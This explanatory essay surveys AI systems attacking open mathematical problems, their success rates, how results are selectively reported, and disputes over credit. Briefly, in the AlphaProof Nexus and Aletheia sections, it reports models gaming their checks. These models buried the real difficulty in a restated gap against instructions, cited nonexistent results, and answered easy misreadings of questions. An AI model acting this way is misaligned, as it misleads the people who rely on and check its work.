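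Other systems soon caught up with AlphaEvolve on several problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. In the 2026 comparison by Gideoni and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve packed 26 circles into a unit square with radii totaling 2.63598, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. ShinkaEvolve's developers had already reported the 2.63598 total, and no method in the comparison beat it.

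When Gideoni and colleagues found the improved Fourier bound of 0.3482, better bounds already existed. According to Georgiev and colleagues, mathematicians had reached 0.3283 with a different family of polynomials, and others had announced 0.3102.

### Why the method needs partial credit

The scorer has to be fast because the system uses it often. FunSearch had to score each program in at most about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve tests fewer programs and can use around 100 hours of computing on each.

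The score also has to distinguish a near miss from a bad attempt. In the kissing problem, a scorer that only accepted or rejected arrangements would give almost every candidate the same result. Georgiev and colleagues instead added up how far the spheres overlapped, so the search could reduce the total gradually. Once the total was close enough to zero, a theorem guaranteed that an exact arrangement existed nearby.

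A yes-or-no theorem gives the search no number to improve. A proof checker can be fast, but it only accepts or rejects a proof, and doesn't show which of two failed proofs is closer to working. Systems that search for formal proofs also have only this result to rely on in the end. Counting the finished steps is a poor substitute, since the one missing step may contain the whole difficulty.

Searching for a counterexample doesn't always help. A search for one to the Riemann hypothesis could have scored each nontrivial zero of the zeta function by its distance from the critical line. Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, which means every zero would have scored exactly 0 and the search would have had nothing to improve.

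Some problems require both a construction and a proof. A problem at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025-by-2,025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists an optimal arrangement, which uses 2,112 tiles, among AlphaEvolve's results. A scorer can count the tiles in an arrangement, but a full answer also needs a proof that no arrangement uses fewer.

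People can sometimes turn an impossibility proof into a search with a score. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies showed that any function meeting certain conditions gives an upper limit on how densely equal spheres can fill space. A single such function therefore rules out infinitely many packings, and the limit it gives is its score. AlphaEvolve matched Cohn and Elkies's published limits to four digits in lower dimensions and improved on them in some higher ones. This search was possible only because Cohn and Elkies had already proved the theorem that connects such functions to packings.

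## Attempting whole lists of open problems

A proof checker accepts only complete, correct proofs, but a system that searches for proofs can make up for a low success rate by trying many problems. If it has a 1% chance of solving any one problem, a mathematician who runs it on a single problem will almost certainly get nothing, while a company that runs it on 700 can expect about seven solutions. If the company announces the seven solutions without mentioning the 693 failures, the system will look far more capable than it is.

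The most popular list for such attempts is an online catalogue of more than 1,200 problems that Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains it.

### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that searches for proofs in Lean. A person gives it a file that states a theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for any missing step, so the system can outline a proof first and fill in the gaps later.

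In the basic version, a language model edits the file and Lean tries to compile it. If that fails, the model receives the error message and edits the file again. If gaps remain in the proof at the end of a session, the model adds a note on its findings, and the next session starts from there. Several copies of this loop run independently in parallel. The search succeeds when a file compiles with no gaps.

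In the full version, the model can also send a single gap in a proof to AlphaProof, an older system trained on olympiad-level problems in Lean, which may prove the missing step, disprove it or do neither. The copies also share a store of unfinished proofs, as in AlphaEvolve. Lean can't rank unfinished proofs, so a cheaper language model compares them for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system mostly continues from those ranked highest. This lets the search reward partial progress, though the reward depends on a model's judgment.

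Erdős problem 125 involves two lists of numbers. The first contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and the second contains those whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The problem asks how common the sums of one number from each list are. There are gaps wherever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The first list jumps from 121 to 243 and the second from 85 to 256, so no sum lies between 121 + 85 = 206 and 243.

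The model's first outline left the main claim as one large step, which AlphaProof couldn't prove. The model then split the claim into smaller steps, such as finding places where the powers nearly coincide and measuring the gaps there, and AlphaProof proved all of them. The finished proof shows that at some heights the sums make up as small a share of the whole numbers as one likes, which settled a question from 1996.

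Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full version on all 353 Erdős statements that people had written in Lean by then, and stopped after 3,000 sessions if it had found no proof. It solved nine, or 2.5%. Some statements are parts or variants of the same problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine come from seven problems, of which the system unambiguously resolved four. Two of the other three remain open.

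In its failed outlines, the model often moved the whole difficulty into one gap that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. In others, it filled a gap by citing a supposedly known result that did not exist. A hurried reader might have accepted either kind of outline, but Lean rejected both.

### What the few hundred dollars covers

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of language-model calls at a few hundred dollars per solved problem. To compare versions of the system, they reran them on the solved problems and counted the spending on successful runs, including parallel attempts that had not yet found a proof. The figure excludes AlphaProof, which added about $60 per problem, and the attempts on the 344 statements that the system failed to prove. They acknowledge that finding out which problems were tractable also took significant computation.

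In the reruns, the basic version, with no AlphaProof and no shared store, also solved all nine statements. The full version was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest but cost about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof alone and the basic loop with smaller language models each solved none. A strong model therefore seems to have mattered more than an elaborate search. But the test included only statements the full version had already solved, so it doesn't show how the basic version would have done on the whole list.

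A second list allows a fairer comparison. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) contains thousands of conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Google's Gemini model picked 500 that looked interesting but not famous, and suitable for automated proof. Of these, 492 were translated into Lean statements. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus resolved 44 of the 492, or 9%.

Three months later, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested ordinary language models on the same 492 conjectures, with a simple loop and a limit of $50 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147, or 30% (a stricter checker accepted 144). The models were a few months newer than the one in AlphaProof Nexus, so the simple loop doesn't explain the whole result. Adding a library of 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

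Adamczewski also found that the share of conjectures solved rose by roughly ten percentage points each time the spending limit rose tenfold, so each further gain cost far more than the last.

These conjectures were open, but few people had worked on them. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. For 47%, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no references or links. Adamczewski used the Lean statements unchanged, so some may not match the original conjectures. A faulty statement is often easier to prove.

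### Aletheia's 212 answers

Aletheia, another Google DeepMind system, writes its proofs in ordinary language. It has three parts, all of which use Gemini. One proposes a solution, the second looks for mistakes and the third revises, until the second approves the solution or the system gives up. In December 2025 its developers ran it on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's catalogue then listed as open. It returned 212 answers marked as potentially correct, which mathematicians then graded. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) gives the full breakdown of the results.

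| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| No answer that the system approved | 488 |
| Answer too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the question | 50 |
| Correct, by finding a published solution | 5 |
| Correct, but someone had already published another solution | 4 |
| New solution to all or part of the problem | 4 |

The success rate depends heavily on what one counts. Feng and colleagues describe 63 of the 200 graded answers (31.5%) as technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The four new solutions are 0.6% of the problems attempted. The experts thought none of them was substantial enough for a research paper on its own, though the one for problem 1051 led to a paper after people and AI systems generalised it.

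The 50 answers to the wrong question resemble the programs that exploited AlphaEvolve's faulty scorers. When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to answer the easiest reading, even if an expert would have seen at once that it was not the intended one.

A proof checker would have caught the 137 wrong answers but not these 50. AlphaProof Nexus had the same difficulty with problem 125. It first solved the problem under a reading of "density" that its developers had to correct, and it had to prove the corrected version separately.

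Even the count of four seemingly novel solutions could shrink. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty and warn that a model may reproduce an argument from its training data without anyone noticing, although they searched its reasoning for signs of copying. A survey, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), cites a report on the same 700 problems that lists five seemingly novel solutions and eight already in the literature, whereas Feng and colleagues list four and nine.

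### Why Erdős problems suit this approach

Most Erdős problems take a sentence or two to state and need few definitions, so people can translate them into Lean fairly easily. Many are in number theory or combinatorics, where Lean's library covers much of the background. In a field with less coverage, a system might have to formalize standard theory before it could start on the problems.

The catalogue also contains problems that stayed open because hardly anyone had tried them. Erdős scattered his questions across a huge number of papers, and mathematicians sometimes answered one without knowing it was his. Problem 1089, for example, follows from a passing remark in a 1981 paper. Feng and colleagues conclude that many of the problems remained open "out of obscurity rather than difficulty".

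Finding existing solutions was one of the first things AI did well on these problems. In 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the catalogue had not marked as solved, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). Other existing solutions turned up by accident. Problem 397, which Aletheia also solved, was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Liu gives problem 728 as an example of a minor problem that was genuinely open and was solved with known methods.

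AI has done more on the list than such examples show. Bloom has criticised the use of the whole catalogue as a benchmark, but he makes an exception for three problems that experts had worked on for years: the unit distance conjecture (problem 90) and problems 146 and 183. Adamczewski and Bloom call AI's solution of these problems a watershed. A total that counts one of them the same as problem 728 is a poor measure of research ability.

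### Successes without failures

OpenAI solved problems 146 and 183 as part of a release on 1 August 2026. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results from an unreleased version of OpenAI's model Astra. Each is on a problem whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The results include new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and the first proof that non-sofic groups exist. Lean checked all ten results.

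OpenAI estimates that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 each. This leaves out writing the papers and the Lean proofs, and it uses the prices of a different model, Sol. Adamczewski and Bloom later found that Sol's prices were about half of Astra's.

The announcement calls the results "a selection" but doesn't give the number of problems attempted. Astra's ten solutions could have come from 20 attempts, a success rate of one in two, or from 2,000, a rate of one in 200. The $2,000 figure doesn't help determine the rate, because it covers only the problems Astra solved. The rate doesn't affect whether the solutions are correct, but it would matter to a mathematician deciding whether to try Astra on another problem.

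Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also noted that companies often leave out how much computing they used, how much people helped, and how much of a solution was already in the literature.

OpenAI's next large release partly answered this question. On 6 October 2026, the company published 372 results from a newer internal model. They "either resolve or make substantial progress on open problems", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

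This time, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reported how many problems the model had tried, about 4,000. If each result belongs to a different problem, the success rate is about 9%. The share of problems fully solved must be lower if some results are only partial progress. Palazzolo's *How OpenAI Beat Math* counts papers instead of results and puts the total at 722.

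OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. This average covers only successes, as does the cost figure for AlphaProof Nexus. The release also includes summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, which is more than outsiders have for the Jacobian counterexample.

### The 2,600 problems solved in a weekend

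On 1 December 2026, news outlets reported that AI had solved more than 2,600 mathematical problems within days. The source was Left to Solve, a website built by an 18-year-old engineering student in France. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems* describes volunteers who spent the Thanksgiving weekend using their own AI subscriptions to work on open problems through the site.

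新智元's *全球AI数学大会战！48小时攻破2400道难题，幕后竟是18岁少年* (2026) reported that the site listed more than 50,000 problems and that 2,400 were solved in the first 48 hours. By 1 December the number solved was 2,616, according to IBTimes UK's *Teenager Builds AI Maths Platform Between Classes* (2026). That is about 5% of the list, but it is a success rate only if the volunteers tried every problem.

IBTimes UK notes that experts want people to examine the 2,616 reported solutions. These far outnumber the problems in Bloom's catalogue, so most probably answer questions that few mathematicians had worked on. Even when a solution has a Lean proof, someone has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the answer is new and of interest. The first round of human grading for Aletheia's 212 answers took until 21 December, nearly two weeks after the system had finished.

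### Lists chosen in advance

One remedy for selective reporting is to fix the list of problems before anyone runs a model. The research group Epoch AI keeps two such lists. The first, FrontierMath: Open Problems, contains problems whose solutions would be objects a program can check, such as a Hadamard matrix of size 668. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model gets four tries per problem, with up to a million tokens of output per try. A solution counts only after a mathematician has confirmed it.

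The list had 50 problems at the end of July 2026 and 49 by mid-September, after Epoch AI removed one. *FrontierMath* records that Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI in August. Other cases were harder to classify. Epoch AI at first credited people with solving a problem about a symmetry group called M23, although one of the solvers said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, and applied the label to several.

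Even a fixed list can change in ways that affect the success rate. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported the solution of a conjecture that two mathematicians had published in 2019 and failed to prove. Epoch AI later dropped the problem as not notable enough, which removed a success from the count. It has also stopped showing failed attempts on its website. Some problems may also be unsolvable, because each requires a witness that may not exist. Epoch AI estimates that this is true of 10% to 40% of them, so even a perfect system would fall short of 100%.

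The second list, FrontierMath Erdős, avoids that difficulty by requiring a Lean proof or disproof of each conjecture. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026, looking for ones that would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person solved them. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each, with a limit of $300. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

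They also gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, which brought its total to five solutions. One of the extra solutions disproved what Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. Powers of 2 such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2^n.

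In repeated attempts, Astra solved one conjecture all six times and another all four times. It succeeded in four out of ten attempts on the remaining three, but all 172 of its attempts on 56 other conjectures failed. If chance alone determined which conjectures Astra solved, its successes would have been spread more evenly. Running the same model a few more times is unlikely to help with most of the conjectures it failed to solve.

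| List | System | Attempted | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems | Aletheia | 700 | 4 new | 0.6% |
| Erdős statements in Lean | AlphaProof Nexus | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| 68 chosen Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| OEIS conjectures | Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | 147 | 30% |
| First Proof | Aletheia, best of two runs | 10 | 6 | 60% |

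First Proof is a set of ten problems that came up in mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians had solved them but not yet published the solutions. Experts disagreed about one of the six answers from the AI system Aletheia. OpenAI also tried all ten problems, as it explains in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Feng and colleagues report that experts accepted five of OpenAI's answers, which it had produced with some human guidance.

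AlphaProof Nexus's success rate was about three and a half times as high on the OEIS conjectures as on the Erdős statements. Aletheia's rate rose a hundredfold from its first list to its second, though it used a newer model for the second. Success rates therefore depend on both the system and the list, and a rate measured on one list can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of problems.

### Using up the supply

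Feng and colleagues describe research problems as effectively "single use". Once somebody publishes a solution, later models may have seen it in training or can look it up, so the problem no longer tests whether they could have found it.

Bloom keeps adding to the catalogue of Erdős problems, so it has not run out. It had 685 open problems in October 2025 and 652 in August 2026, after ten months of heavy use by AI systems. But the problems that get solved are mostly the easier ones, so the same system should have a lower success rate when run again on those that remain. New models can solve harder problems, as the jump from 44 to 147 on the OEIS conjectures suggests, but they also use up the problems faster.

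People need time to produce good replacements. For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI pays mathematicians to propose problems and has a checking program written for each one. It withdrew two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

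## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

When a company works through a list of open problems, it usually uses a modest amount of computing on each and accepts that most attempts will fail. In September 2026, OpenAI instead put about 10,000 AI agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The agents, copies of a language model that could run code and message each other, solved it in less than four days.

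### What it means for a fluid to blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a moving fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The alternative is a blowup, in which the speed somewhere in the fluid grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

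A simplified example shows how a fluid could reach infinite speed without infinite energy. Suppose a swirl repeatedly shrinks to half its size in every direction while its speed doubles. Its volume falls by a factor of eight each time. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times the square of speed, so the swirl's energy halves. Each round covers half the distance at twice the speed, so it takes a quarter as long as the one before. If the first round takes one second, infinitely many rounds take 4/3 seconds in total. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, works against this, but friction and acceleration both grow by a factor of eight per round, so it isn't obvious whether friction would stop the swirl from speeding up.

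The official problem consists of four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the prize question. Statement A is that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth in unlimited space, and B is the same claim for a space that repeats periodically. C and D are the claims that, in those same two settings, a smooth force acting on a smooth flow can lead to a blowup.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the official problem on 8 September. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force produces a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The vortex shrinks and speeds up without limit, while its energy stays finite.

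The problem remains hard even when a force is allowed. One could choose any flow that blows up, put it into the equations and call whatever is left over the force, but this force will normally blow up too. A solution requires a flow in which the huge terms for acceleration, pressure and friction cancel so precisely that only a smooth force remains.

### The method that people had already developed

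For a long time, most experts usually wrote the equations without the force, assuming it didn't affect whether a blowup was possible, according to Scientific American. In 2013 Thomas Hou and Guo Luo used computer simulations to find a promising blowup for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, inside a cylinder whose two halves spin in opposite directions. Similar computer-assisted techniques then became the main approach, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. In a 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead used the force and no computer. He developed this approach with Diego Córdoba, who had supervised the dissertation.

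Their idea was to build the flow in layers. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, Tao (2026) writes the equation of motion as N(u) = f, where u is the flow and f the force. They start with a flow whose force is smooth and add a small, rapidly varying correction that grows shortly before the blowup. The correction has to satisfy the equations almost exactly by itself, so the force hardly needs to change. They then add a finer correction to the new flow, and so on forever. As Tao (2026) explained in a shorter post, the existing flow amplifies each new layer exponentially, while the new layer barely affects the existing flow.

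Each layer's force is smooth, but the sum of infinitely many may not be. Suppose a layer adds a ripple sin(Nx)/N² to the force, where N is large. Its slope is at most 1/N, but its second derivative reaches 1 and its third reaches N, which grows without limit as the layers get finer. For the total force to be smooth, the ripples have to shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/N. By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had constructed a blowup for a version of the Euler equations, but its force was rough.

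Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who is at New York University, spent about a year on this gap with the help of Claude and OpenAI's models. On 15 August they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They published it on 7 September, and Tao wrote the same day that their variant of the method would very likely extend to Navier–Stokes.

### How OpenAI ran the search

OpenAI's effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had been training a new model since 28 August and decided to try it on all the open ones, along with a few other major problems. The agents worked in groups of various sizes and could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. People influenced the search at several points:

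| Decision by OpenAI's researchers | Effect on the search |
|---|---|
| Choose the Millennium problems after hearing the rumour | Limited the effort to a few targets that might be within reach |
| Give A and B to some groups, and C and D to others | Ensured that some agents would look only for a blowup with a force |
| Add easier related problems | Led to a proof for the Euler equations |
| Move agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes | Concentrated the computing on one target |
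| Show these agents the Euler proof | Gave them a solved example to start from |
| Ask groups to try different approaches | Widened the search, so that one bad idea could not sink every group |
| Collect the groups' best ideas with Codex and pass them on | Let groups build on each other's partial results |
| Switch to a newer version of the model | Improved the guide itself partway through |

The Euler result surprised OpenAI's researchers. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a blowup with no outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge did not yet have. One group, which had received ideas collected from the others, produced the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it.

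OpenAI counts 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes, or about 13 million tokens per agent. A person reading 250 tokens a minute without a break would need almost a thousand years to read all 130 billion. Across all the problems, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens, and OpenAI announced no solution to any other Millennium problem.

Choosing between proof and disproof removes only half the possibilities, so its size is two by the measure of insight used for earlier cases. Telling a group to use a force probably helped much more, because it pointed the agents to a method that few people were using. Unlike the FunSearch paper, the announcement does not compare the run with one that lacked any of these steps, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each contributed.

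The rumour was wrong about Navier–Stokes, but it also gave people a reason to search. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares it to computer security, where hearing that a program has a flaw can be enough for someone to set AI agents to find it. Knowing that a problem is solvable makes it worth spending far more on the search, in this case several million dollars by one OpenAI estimate.

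The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it does not show that the written proof OpenAI released with it is correct. In an October paper that Torres lists, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two proofs do not correspond. A mathematician who studies the written version therefore has to check it separately.

### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster accused OpenAI of learning about the pair's progress and then rushing to pursue the same approach. He also asked whether OpenAI had used the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into Codex. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication. The company said in its announcement that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

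OpenAI acknowledges that the pair were first to solve the Euler problem with a force, but its executives' descriptions of the two Navier–Stokes efforts are hard to reconcile. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told a press briefing that the company's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to theirs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different.

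Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their method, and statements C and D in the official description of the problem explicitly allow a force, so a similar method is not evidence of copying. Charles Fefferman, who wrote that description, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story.

Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the force in November. Tao (2026) describes their work, which relied heavily on AI, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They computed an approximate flow that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales, like the shrinking swirl in the example above, and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao calls this one of the expected paths to the result.

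### Months of guidance for the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day, but it came from a very different process. Torres cites a report by Konstantin Kakaes that describes months of repeated work with Claude under Alpöge's expert guidance.

Anthropic had tried the problem in August with much less guidance. According to its record, that session was a single 54-hour conversation between one person and a copy of Claude that acted as coordinator. The coordinator wrote briefs for other copies and did almost no mathematics itself. A brief gave the target, the earlier reports to read and usually the coordinator's forecast of the result. It also required a control case, a function or number system that resembles the real one but for which the hypothesis is false. An argument that works equally well for the control case must contain a mistake, so this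 rule let the agents discard many bad proofs without finding the error in each.

The session did not prove the hypothesis, but Anthropic reports that it led to a new result. The contrast with November suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but he also had far more time and may have had a stronger model.

Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of Lean code and published no paper, because a written version would have filled more than 250,000 pages. The 76,000-line rewrite is about 220 times shorter than the original 17 million lines, and Rubinstein reports that six checking programs accepted it. Another edition, of about 300,000 lines, is meant to be easier to read. Most of the original lines were evidently unnecessary, so the length of a machine's first proof is a poor measure of how difficult the theorem is.

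### Search or new ideas

Buckmaster described the progress that he and Alpöge had made with AI as a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Nobody has solved chess or Go by exhaustive search. The best programs win because they are good at choosing which moves to examine. Many people still say that AI has solved both games, and in *After Math* the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether it is about to "solve" mathematics in the same way.

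The Navier–Stokes run depended even more on such choices. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and listing them would take 3 trillion tokens, 23 times as many as the agents used. Trying texts blindly would therefore have failed. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, makes the same point about these problems in general and compares the agents to a research team, in that they draw on published work, propose a strategy, split it into smaller claims and abandon dead ends.

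This can fairly be called guided search, but the guide may only be rearranging what people already know. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay from August, Schneier and a co-author (2026) argue that it does little more. They divide AI's results into counterexamples, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, and new uses of known techniques, such as the one that settled the unit distance conjecture. They suggest that an expert in algebraic number theory who had looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture would probably have found it, but that no such expert had a reason to look. Schneier and the co-author had not yet seen an AI system build a substantial new theory to solve a problem, though they expected to, probably "sooner rather than later".

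OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof fits this description well. People had invented the method, and a leading expert thought the remaining step was within reach. The step was still not easy, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not managed it themselves.

### The new code in the unique games proof

OpenAI's October release of 372 results contained a harder test for Schneier's view, a proof of the unique games conjecture. The conjecture concerns large systems of equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around after some fixed number, as hours do on a clock. If all the equations can hold at once, solving them is easy, because one can give any variable any value and work out the variables linked to it, one equation at a time. A few contradictory equations spoil this method, because the errors spread. Subhash Khot conjectured that even when some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations,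 finding one that satisfies 1% is NP-hard, meaning that a fast way to do it would also give a fast way to solve every SAT problem.

The standard way to prove such a claim is to convert a problem already known to be hard into equations of this kind. The conversion writes possible answers in a highly redundant code, so that comparing a few places in the coded text can expose a wrong answer.

One such code is the Hadamard code. For every selection of bits in a message, it records whether the selection contains an odd or even number of 1s, so a three-bit message becomes eight records. A noise test alters a selection slightly and checks whether the record stays the same. If the test adds or removes each bit with a probability of 1%, the record changes 1% of the time for a message with a single 1 and about 43% of the time for a message with a hundred. Most long messages therefore fail the test.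 The long code avoids this by first turning each message into a string with exactly one 1, but it needs 256 records for a three-bit message.

Earlier attempts to prove the conjecture used these two codes and got stuck. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, quotes text messages sent on the night of the release by Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem since about 2009. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help, but wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built recursively and unlike the codes people had used.

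This first impression has held up so far. Moshkovitz spent the following weeks studying the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other experts, as well as GPT-6 Astra. At the end of October she still considered the code the proof's main innovation and described it as "Hadamard with a noise test". She also picked out two smaller ideas that may be useful elsewhere, one of them a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) summarises the three-hour lecture Moshkovitz gave in November. She explained how the new tree-based code gets around the limits of the old ones, but did not reach the soundness analysis, the part of the argument which shows that no choice of values does well when the original problem has no solution.

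The code is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only combine existing techniques. It is weaker evidence that AI can build new theories, because it fills a gap in a strategy people had already worked out. Whether the code counts as new theory may depend on what others do with it. Moshkovitz also suspected at first that there might be a more natural proof using a known code.

In the same month, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns SAT problems with at most three variables in each condition. The hypothesis says that the time any method needs to solve a problem with n variables grows at least as fast as cⁿ for some c above 1. Aaronson reports that the model found a method whose time grows roughly like e^(n/√log n). The divisor √log n is only about 3 for 10,000 variables and 4.3 for 100 million, so the gain over cⁿ grows far too slowly to matter much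 in practice. But the model's idea shrinks a search, so it counts as an insight under the definition used here.

### What readers have found since

Some AI proofs are fairly easy to understand. In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced that a Claude model had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can answer certain yes-or-no questions. Aaronson writes that experts had already understood the proof and that four of them had written a clear account of it. He thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture themselves given some more years.

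Tao considers understanding of this kind the main purpose of such work, and solving the problem only a proxy for it. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The layered method avoided this in part because its inventors had published it before the agents started. People can also read the November proof for the unforced Euler equations.

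The Riemann proof is much harder to judge. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of two large modern theories: arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which connects number theory with the study of symmetry. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. So much use of existing work sounds like recombination on a very large scale. Pagel thinks the code almost certainly also contains new connections between branches of mathematics and perhaps new techniques, but this is still a guess because nobody had read all 17 million lines. Rubinstein has started to list the published results that the code relies on, which should make it easier to see which parts are new.

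## Research where each check is an experiment

A computer can check a proof that nobody has read in full, but many scientific claims have no such checker. A program can estimate whether a crystal would be stable or whether a molecule would block an enzyme, but to find out for certain, somebody has to make the substance and measure it. Searches in these fields therefore tend to filter a long list of candidates with a quick calculation, then test some of those that pass with slow experiments.

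### How a filter's errors limit a search

Suppose 100 of a million candidate compounds would work, and a laboratory can test 100 compounds a year. If it picked compounds at random, it would find a working one about once a century.

Suppose a program passes 90% of the good compounds and only 1% of the useless ones. That leaves 90 good compounds and 9,999 useless, so one in 112 works, and the laboratory finds one roughly every 13 months. The program has cut the number of tests per success from 10,000 to 112, which makes it an insight of size 89.

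| Search | Compounds that pass | Share that work | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| Filter passes 90% of good, 1% of useless | 10,089 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| The same filter, ten times as many candidates | 100,890 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| Filter passes all good, 1% of useless | 10,099 | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| Filter passes 90% of good, 0.1% of useless | 1,090 | 8.3% | 8.3 |

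Making the list ten times longer doesn't yield more working compounds, because the laboratory still tests only 100 and the same share of them work. If the filter also passed the ten good compounds it now rejects, that would barely help. But a filter that let through a tenth as many useless compounds would help as much as making the laboratory nine times faster.

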